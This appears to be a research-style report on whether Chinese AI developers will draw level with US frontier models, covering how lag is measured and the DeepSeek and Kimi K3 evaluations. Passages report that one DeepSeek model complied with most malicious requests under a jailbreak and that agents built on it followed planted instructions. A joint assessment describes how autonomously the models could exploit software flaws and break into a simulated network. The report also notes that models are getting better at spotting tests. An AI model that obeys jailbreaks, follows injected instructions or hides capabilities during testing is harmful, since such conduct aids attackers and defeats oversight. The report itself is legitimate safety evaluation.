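# Whether a Chinese developer will reach the AI frontier, and what that would mean for global risk

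## What reaching the frontier means and how a lag is counted

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and software agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. US companies have led so far, with Chinese companies some months behind. *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) describes the Chinese companies as catching up rapidly, even though US-led restrictions keep the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Whether one of these companies draws level matters for trade and military power. It also affects the chance of a worldwide disaster, because whoever builds the most capable model decides how to test it, what protections to add and whether to publish it.

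### The developers

Three US companies compete for the lead. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models that run it, Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Google makes Gemini. Others, such as xAI and Meta, also train large models, but Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, treats the frontier as largely a contest among the first three.

Four Chinese developers matter most here. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund and was little known until early 2025, when its sudden success wiped about $1 trillion off the value of US technology stocks. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing-based startup according to NDTV, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, a spin-out from Tsinghua University that older sources call Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models.

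ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and many others follow them. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models and argues that this spread protects the country's position, because one or two firms can fail without taking China out of the contest. The spread also affects how a lag is counted. The best Chinese model may come from a different company every few months, so a forecast for one company can differ from a forecast for the country.

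### Level in one field, level overall, and ahead

In this report, the frontier is the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached at a given time. Definitions differ on whether the capability must be general. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, reserves "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose systems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a World Internet Conference report with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, also counts models at the frontier of a specialised domain. ByteDance's video generator Seedance is among the most capable systems of its kind, so ByteDance is at the frontier only under the wider definition.

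A Chinese model can thus, for example, match the best US models at writing code but trail them in mathematics. Parity is a stronger condition, which requires the best Chinese model to be as capable overall as the best US model released at the same time. Gul doubts that one Chinese company will ever outperform the leading US developers on every measure, and expects different companies to lead in different fields. If that happened, headlines about China "catching up" could be accurate about individual fields for years without China ever reaching parity.

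Leading goes beyond reaching the frontier and requires different means. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists three ways a developer with fewer chips might compete: invent better methods faster than its rivals, copy their methods, or train on their models' outputs. Only the first could take a developer past the frontier. The other two mainly help it catch up, although a developer that has caught up needs a smaller breakthrough to get ahead.

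All of this concerns the public frontier, which includes only released models. Developers use their models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of its Mythos Preview model from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on April 7. The newsletter analysis *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) still counts from the April date, because nobody outside the companies knows the internal dates for most other models. Its author suspects that US developers test their models for safety more thoroughly than Chinese ones do, and that this could add another month to the true lag. That is a guess, but the direction is plausible, because longer testing delays releases and makes the public frontier look lower than the real one.

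### Two kinds of lag

To measure how far one developer trails another overall, an analyst has to put their models on a single scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark (a standardised test) depends on the model's ability and on the benchmark's difficulty (the ability needed to score 50%) and slope (how sharply scores rise with ability). A single calculation finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the observed scores, so models can be compared even if they have not all taken the same tests.

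Given such a scale, scaling01 distinguishes two lags. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was at the trailing model's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the trailing developer will need to reach today's frontier. The two can differ greatly, as an invented example shows.

| Release date | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | US | 100 |
| April 1 | US | 110 |
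| August 1 | US | 120 |
| September 1 | Chinese | 113 |

No US model scored exactly 113, the Chinese model's score, so the date when the US frontier reached that level has to be estimated. Counting from the April US model, the nearest below that score, gives a lag of five months, which is too long because that model was weaker than the Chinese one. Counting from the August US model, the nearest above, gives one month, which is too short because that model was a good deal stronger. The releases alone support only a range of one to five months. A straight line between the April and August scores passes 113 in the second week of May, which gives a lag of a little under four months, but that figure depends on US progress having been steady between the two releases.

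Epoch AI measures the lag by a fixed rule. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and counts the time since the leading US model was last no better, treating scores within one point as equal. In the example, the last such day was July 31, so the rule gives a lag of about one month, the bottom of the range. If the Chinese model had scored 119, it would have counted as equal to the August model, and the lag would have been zero.

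Under this rule, the lag grows by a day every day if no new Chinese model appears. By December 1 it would be four months, even though the Chinese model had not changed. A new US model that scored 130 in October would not affect the backward-looking lag, because the date on which the US frontier passed 113 would stay the same. The lag can therefore look short even as the leader's advantage in score grows.

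The forward-looking lag does reflect such a jump, but it is a forecast. On September 1 the Chinese developer needs seven more points to reach 120. If it gains two points a month, it will get there in three and a half months, in mid-December. If it gains one point a month, it will get there the following April. scaling01 counts from the release of the leading model, which would add a month in each case. The US developers in the example gained 20 points in seven months. At that pace their frontier would be near 133 by mid-December, so a Chinese developer that reached 120 then would still be behind. A trailing developer catches up only if it improves faster than the leader for long enough, which could happen because the leader slows down.

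Analysts can avoid some of the trouble with steps by fitting a smooth line through each country's record-setting releases and measuring the time between the two lines. scaling01 prefers this method because it treats both countries alike and shows whether the lag is growing or shrinking. But the result depends on the shape of line chosen, and a smooth line will hide a sudden break in the trend, which is what an observer looking for a catch-up most wants to see.

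The measured lag depends on which benchmarks are used as well as how it is calculated. Questions from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. *How far behind are open models?* therefore reports the lag separately for eight private benchmarks and nine public ones.

### Compute, export controls and distillation

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Analysts often count it in equivalents of the H100, a chip from the US company Nvidia. More compute lets a developer run more experiments, train larger models and serve more users. It may also come to matter because a company with more chips can run more copies of its best model on its own AI research. Epoch AI considers compute the biggest single factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and thinks using it efficiently can partly make up for having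 less.

US export controls act on this factor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes two rules that the US Commerce Department issued on October 7, 2022, restricting China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips, develop and maintain supercomputers, and manufacture advanced chips. The rules also covered certain products made outside the United States. They required licences for goods going to Chinese factories that make chips above set technical thresholds, such as logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer with non-planar transistors. Applications for Chinese-owned factories would face a presumption of denial. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories develop or produce chips.

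The stated reasons for the rules were concerns about weapons of mass destruction, faster military decision-making, autonomous military systems, and surveillance and other human rights abuses. One official also cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. At a briefing the following week, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), the Bureau tied the rules to National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's aim to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. A long Chinese lag was therefore part of the purpose from the start. The stated reasons did not include the safety of Chinese AI models, and the rules did not address how a developer tests or releases a model.

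Distillation can partly make up for a shortage of compute. A "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a more powerful "teacher", so its developer benefits from the compute someone else used to train the teacher. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese developers of doing this with their models without permission, and that Beijing calls the accusations baseless.

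### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps them private and lets people use the model only through its own service, where it can watch for abuse, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. Open release benefits research and users with few resources, but Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it where no one is monitoring them.

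Epoch AI observes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the US models at the frontier are closed. The lag of Chinese models behind US ones therefore looks similar to the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. They are still separate quantities, and companies change their release policies. Baidu began releasing open-weight models after DeepSeek succeeded with them, and by April 2026 Alibaba was showing signs of moving toward closed models. A closed Chinese model at parity with US models would pose different problems from an open-weight one.

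### Two routes to a global catastrophe

Global catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a worldwide scale. One route to it is misuse, where people deliberately use a model to do great damage, such as through cyberattacks or biological weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The other route is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This can happen without anyone intending harm. One early difficulty is that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a developer may overlook a dangerous capability before release.

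Qiao and colleagues also place loss of control among the catastrophic risks, alongside deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities, but caution that the conditions that could trigger such outcomes are poorly understood. A developer's rank matters differently for misuse and for loss of control. Misuse depends mainly on whether a model is capable enough to help an attacker and whether attackers can get access to it, and a model some months behind the frontier may meet both conditions. Loss of control is more likely to begin with the most capable and autonomous systems, possibly inside a company before any release, so a developer's own precautions matter more the closer it comes to the frontier.

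### Three questions

Will parity come? The evidence on this consists of measured lags, rates of improvement, supplies of chips and the effect of restrictions.

How much parity would add to global catastrophic risk depends on how a Chinese developer's precautions compare with those of its US rivals, whether it publishes its weights, and how the US developers react to a competitor that has caught up with them, so a short lag alone does not settle the question. US developers might cut their own testing short to stay ahead, in which case some of the added risk would come from American models.

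A separate question is whether safety practice at Chinese developers would improve before they reach parity. Safety practice includes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, and frontier safety frameworks, which set out in advance the protections a developer will apply once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. Twelve companies worldwide published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Weak practice today is a poor guide to practice at the date of parity, and the quality of a developer's framework doesn't show whether parity is near. Improvement is also harder to date than parity, because outsiders can see when a framework was published but often cannot check whether the developer followed it for a particular model. Qiao and colleagues found verification to be one of the weaker areas in most of the 24 countries whose preparations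 they assessed.

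## DeepSeek from R1 to V4 Pro: how far behind, and by which test

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. Until then, most estimates of the Chinese lag were impressions. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, thought the United States was "two or three years" ahead of China (Fortune, 2024). By November he had told an audience at Harvard that the United States was falling behind (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). OODA Loop's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to three months* quotes Lee Kai-fu, founder of the Chinese startup 01.AI and a former head of Google China, as recalling a lag of six to nine months in everything. Many other Chinese technology leaders had said they were far behind (The Standard).

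Epoch AI measured the gap for open-weight models from any country, not just China. According to TIME, it found in November 2024 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about a year. The leading example was an American model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

R1 was a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this type of model with o1-preview on September 12, 2024. R1 reached several of the same benchmark scores 4.3 months later, a much shorter lag than the year given by Epoch AI. According to IGCC, a University of California institute that studies global conflict, R1 caught Western attention because DeepSeek appeared to have used so little computing power. By March 2025 Lee put the gap at three months in some areas. *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’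 AI gap with U.S* (Lim, 2025) reported the view of the Washington think tank CSIS that the US could no longer realistically expect to lead by more than a year or two.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek had trained it to predict text using 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek turned it into a reasoning model.

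DeepSeek began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning alone, with no human-written solutions to imitate. In this method, the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The problems came from fields such as mathematics, coding and logic, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run the model's code on test cases. R1-Zero received one reward for a correct answer and another, of equal weight, for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

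For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm compared the reward *r* of each answer with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format, but only four are correct. Those four earn 1 and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for a correct answer and −0.6 for a wrong one. Training raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong ones. PPO, an older method, needs a second model, usually of similar size, to estimate how well an attempt is likely to go. Using the group's average instead saves memory and computation, which helps a company short of chips.

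On the 2024 edition of AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work without being shown how. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on thousands of readable examples, then used reinforcement learning, then trained it on about 800,000 examples, and finally used reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, only 1.9 percentage points higher than R1-Zero. The extra stages mostly improved how well it followed instructions and how much people would like its answers.

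OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not copy it directly. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train the base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they did not add such material on purpose.

The method needs a quick, reliable automatic check, which limited what R1 could do. R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. It was not much better than its predecessor at software engineering, because tests of that work are slow to run and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on them. R1 had therefore nearly caught up at solving self-contained problems but was much weaker at tasks that require acting over many steps.

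### How the lag grew again

OpenAI released o3, the successor to o1, on April 16, 2025, less than three months after R1. No Chinese model had yet passed o3 when Epoch AI compared Chinese and US models around the start of 2026. Every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The 14-month gap ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it.

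The seven-month average is a poor guide to the lag on any particular date, because the lag shrank until R1 and grew afterwards. A comparison of open-weight and closed models across 17 benchmarks also shows that the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since.

In December 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that included scores for several older models. The table shows where the gap was, giving the percentage of tasks solved on three of the benchmarks CAISI used: repairing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified), hacking challenges (Cybench) and competition mathematics (SMT 2025).

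| Model | Released | Software | Hacking | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 25.4 | 16.7 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 44.6 | 35.5 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 54.8 | 40.0 | 86.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 56.2 | 40.0 | 93.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 91.8 |

Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, and it slightly outscored GPT-5 in mathematics. In software and hacking, it remained behind both GPT-5 and Opus 4, even though Opus 4 was almost six months older. Chinese developers had more than doubled R1's score on software tasks within a year. After V3.1, their hacking score did not change on Cybench but rose from 36.7% to 50.5% on CVE-Bench, the other hacking benchmark CAISI used.

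CAISI evaluated R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 in September 2025 and reported that the best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1, the strongest of the three. When testers used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards), R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents running on frontier US models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. The last two results are evidence about DeepSeek's precautions rather than its distance from the frontier.

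### What CAISI found about V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24, 2026, as an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for each token. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model can work with a million tokens at once. At that length, it needs 27% of the computation per token that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needs, and a tenth of the memory for storing earlier text.

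The report compares V4 Pro with three leading US models. V4 Pro had the highest rating on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, 3206 to GPT-5.4's 3168, and almost tied with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, 80.6% to 80.8%. It was well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on a test of factual knowledge, 57.9% to 75.6%, and on Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 38.3% to 60.9%.

CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the benchmarks were held out, meaning that their questions are not public. One was PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a limited number of outside parties may have seen. CAISI (2026) reported these results, in percent except for the last row:

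| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
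| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Estimated ability | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. It said the model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old, on the figures DeepSeek had published.

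The two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's data, but DeepSeek itself estimated in its technical report that V4 Pro was about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. In DeepSeek's internal tests on agent tasks, V4 Pro scored above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to Opus 4.5, which was then five months old.

### What the ability scores mean

CAISI calculates ability with a simpler version of item response theory than the one behind Epoch AI's index. It treats each task as an exam question with a single property, its difficulty δ, and each model as a student with a single ability θ. The probability that the model solves the task is

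p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the difference is zero and the model solves the task half the time.

Under this formula, a model's odds of success, meaning its chance of solving a task divided by its chance of failing, are e raised to the power θ − δ. Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels out δ, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task, however hard the task is.

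CAISI reports θ on a scale like that of Elo ratings in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro has even odds on a task, GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1, and it solves the task about 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves only 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 60% of the time, and on an easy task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 99% of the time. The difference in success rates is large in the middle of the range and almost disappears on easy tasks, which is one reason the mathematics benchmarks, where every score is 90% or above, are a poor measure of the lag.

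Both overall ability scores have a margin of error of 28 points, too small to change this result. The assumption that a model has one general ability is a bigger source of doubt. V4 Pro outscored Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, but its overall score is 199 points lower because it was far behind in cyber, abstract reasoning and PortBench.

The result also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI weights each domain equally and splits that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. For these nine tests, that would give 20% each to CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2, the only tests in their domains, and 10% to PortBench. V4 Pro's three worst results would therefore make up half of the total, and the three mathematics tests together a fifth. The actual shares may differ somewhat, because CAISI fitted its model to 16 benchmarks and 35 AI models. V4 Pro's cyber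 score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only a sample of the tasks and inferred the rest. Someone who cared mostly about science and mathematics could reasonably weight the tests differently and get a much shorter lag. But equal weights are easier to defend for judging parity, which concerns overall capability.

### Why other measures give a shorter lag

Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, half CAISI's figure. But the two organisations hardly disagree about how capable the models are, since both place the Chinese frontier in the spring of 2026 close to GPT-5. On Epoch AI's index, three Chinese models from April, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max and Z.ai's GLM-5.1, scored between 149.9 and 151.6, and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI describes the average gap between open and closed models on the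 index as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Much of the difference comes from how CAISI and Epoch AI count the months. CAISI counts from GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025. Epoch counts from the last day on which the leading US model was no better than the Chinese one. By Epoch's scores, the US frontier hardly moved between GPT-5 and Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro on November 18. A Chinese model that equalled GPT-5 in late April 2026 was therefore eight and a half months behind by CAISI's method and a little over five by Epoch's. If CAISI is right about V4 Pro's level, the timing of US releases alone cannot bring the lag below that range.

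The estimated lag is also sensitive to small revisions in the index. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in Epoch AI's data from around the end of 2025 and 146.5 in the version from the following spring. Under Epoch AI's rule, that change, together with smaller ones to the US scores, cuts the model's lag on its release day from about seven and a half months to just under four. The margin of error on the later score spans about nine points. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag of open-weight models at three months. The later figure of four months might reflect a real increase, but revisions like these could easily produce a one-month difference.

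*How far behind is open-source AI?* gives the shortest lag for V4 Pro, 2.2 months, compared with 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. The analysis uses the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and matches V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. But Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized model, and in Epoch AI's data Gemini 3 Pro had already scored slightly higher in November 2025. Even if V4 Pro was as capable as Sonnet 4.6, it may have been about five months behind the frontier.

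#### Arena votes

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 gave the impression of near parity. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that the best US model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points, or 2.7%, on Arena. In May 2023 the US lead had been more than 300 points. Arena is a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into ratings on an Elo-type scale.

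The percentage has no useful meaning because the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary and only differences between ratings predict how users will vote. The two ratings were around 1,450, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would reduce the gap to 1.6% without changing any predicted vote. The 39-point difference predicts that users will prefer Opus 4.6 about 56% of the time, compared with at least 85% for the US leader in 2023.

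So the gap in users' preferences really had become small. But users tend to ask questions that both models can answer, and their votes then depend on tone, length and layout. Such preferences can differ greatly from success on hard tasks. In DeepSeek's own blind test on 30 Chinese office tasks, human judges rated V4 Pro's work as equal to or better than Opus 4.6's in 63% of comparisons. In CAISI's tests, however, Opus 4.6's odds of solving a given task were about three times those of V4 Pro.

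#### Public and private benchmarks

In the comparison across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in spring 2026 were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Restricting the comparison to Chinese models makes little difference for the period since mid-2024. CAISI's eight-month estimate and the shorter lag implied by DeepSeek's figures fit this pattern. The usual explanations for the difference are that public questions leak into training data and that developers tune their models to the tests they expect to report.

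That is probably part of the explanation, but CAISI's table shows a similar drop for a small US model. V4 Pro scored 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified and 44% on the held-out PortBench, while GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% and 41%. If the drop were evidence that DeepSeek had tuned its model to public tests, it would be equally strong evidence that OpenAI had. PortBench may simply be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. Private benchmarks can also exaggerate the lag. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups sometimes lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one private mathematics benchmark.

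Some of the disagreement between DeepSeek and CAISI comes from different scores on the same questions. Their results for V4 Pro are nearly identical on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On SWE-bench Verified, however, DeepSeek reported 80.6% and CAISI measured 74%, while their scores for Opus 4.6 differed by only two points. The gap had been much larger for R1, which scored 49.2% in DeepSeek's paper and 25.4% in CAISI's tests. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than those of other testers, probably because it uses different instructions, supporting software and limits on how much text a model may process. A model that works well only with its developer's own set-up will score lower when others test it. An outsider's result may be the better guide to what buyers or attackers could do with the model, but it may understate what DeepSeek itself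 could do with it.

### Whether CAISI's tests can be trusted

Nobody outside CAISI can check its PortBench results, because it has published neither the tasks nor a full description of the test. Publishing the tasks would defeat their purpose, but outsiders must then trust the government, which is not neutral. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also issues the export controls on China. When CAISI published its September 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

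In response to suspicions of cherry-picking, CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. This rules out dropping tests on which V4 Pro did well, and the published table includes several of those. But CAISI could still have chosen domains in which Chinese models were already known to be weak, since its 2025 evaluations had found them weak in cyber and software engineering. The commitment also does not make PortBench any easier to check. The chart CAISI used to contrast its findings with DeepSeek's is selective too, because CAISI's side shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged, though the ability score of 800 is based on all the tests.

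Other evidence suggests that any bias is modest. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported findings that favoured DeepSeek, including that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest comparable US model, on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in September 2025 a comparable US model had cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best. Epoch AI, which has no part in US export policy, placed other leading Chinese models from the same month near GPT-5 as well. Even without PortBench, V4 Pro is 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, which a separate foundation developed, and 14 points behind on the cyber test.

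The evidence therefore favours a lag of five to eight months for V4 Pro, longer than the gap of about four months between o1-preview and R1. DeepSeek's models improved a great deal in the 15 months between R1 and V4 Pro, but US developers' models improved slightly faster. The V4 Pro estimate describes the spring of 2026, before the Chinese releases that prompted new measurements from July on.

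## Kimi K3 and the forecasts of when a Chinese model draws level

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish its weights by July 27. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet, almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected China to produce a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until early 2027. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) opened with "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." But scaling01 looked at the same model and concluded that Chinese models had not caught up and never would on current trends.

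### What K3 could and could not do

Moonshot published K3's scores on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Of these US models, Opus 4.8 had been out for 49 days, Fable 5 for 37 days and GPT-5.6 Sol for a week. K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and first in Arena's contest for building web pages. It also tied with Fable 5 for first on KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write code that makes full use of a graphics chip. AI researchers need such code to run experiments cheaply, so this strength could help Moonshot build its next model.

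The choice of benchmarks favoured K3. By scaling01's count, 12 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks covered vision, 12 covered agent tasks, eight covered coding and three covered knowledge and reasoning. None tested hacking, biology, chemistry or how well the model handles very long texts, and none was a serious test of mathematics. The results support the claim that K3 was close to the frontier in coding, but not that it was as good as the US models overall.

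Some observers suspected that Moonshot had also tuned K3 to the tests. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and so hardly a neutral judge, found the model brittle in a way that suggested this (*Import AI 465*). But Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 nearly matched Fable 5 on a test of office work. This counts against the suspicion because the tasks are entirely private, so Moonshot could not have trained on them. K3 scored 1543 on an Elo-type scale and Fable 5 scored 1574, which means Fable 5 would give the better result in about 54% of comparisons. Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, scored 727 points lower than K3. However, K3 was slow, taking nearly an hour per task, and it cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

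In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ranked K3 above Fable 5 on their own set of agent benchmarks but still preferred Fable for their work. They said this was because Anthropic had built better products around its model and because developers can easily train for public benchmarks by practising on similar tasks.

K3 was well behind in mathematics. It scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems.

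#### The joint cyber assessment

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested K3's hacking ability for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They switched off the safeguards on the US models so that refusals would not hide what those models could do.

The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for every stage it reaches. K3 scored 32%, above the 24% of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 but significantly below the best US models. The last and most dangerous stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The best US models reached this stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did not reach it on any.

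The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest US models completed it in six and seven of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own if someone gave it initial access. Real networks are harder to attack, because this one had no active defenders and its builders had deliberately left a way through.

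K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. That is evidence about Moonshot's precautions, and it would be just as troubling in a model further behind. The assessment is limited evidence about the lag, because K3's hosting arrangements restricted the testers to a few evaluations and their overall cyber score for K3 comes from ExploitBench alone. But K3 fell far short on both tests.

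### One model, two extrapolations

scaling01 measured K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index and on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), then extended the trends on each.

| | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| US models just below and above K3 | Opus 4.8, Fable 5 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Lag at K3's launch | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Lag between the fitted trends | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
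| When the trends cross | Late 2027 | Never |

The lags at launch are how old the US models ranked next to Kimi K3 were when it was released. The models next to it on the first index came out in May and June, and those next to it on the ECI came out in February and March.

K3 ranks near different models on each index because the indexes contain different tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 was strong, carry 58% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI gives more influence to hard benchmarks because, according to Epoch AI, results on them reveal more about general capability. Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI score for K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary one from the available results. Most of those came from tests of mathematics, science, factual knowledge and chess, and only a couple came from agent tasks.

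K3's preliminary ECI score was 155.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Earlier, scaling01 had estimated it at 158.3 from K3's score on the other index. The ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the 2.8-point difference between the two estimates corresponds to more than two months of lag.

#### What decides whether the lines cross

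If two developers improve at steady rates, the time until the trailing one draws level is

time = gap in score / (trailing rate − leading rate)

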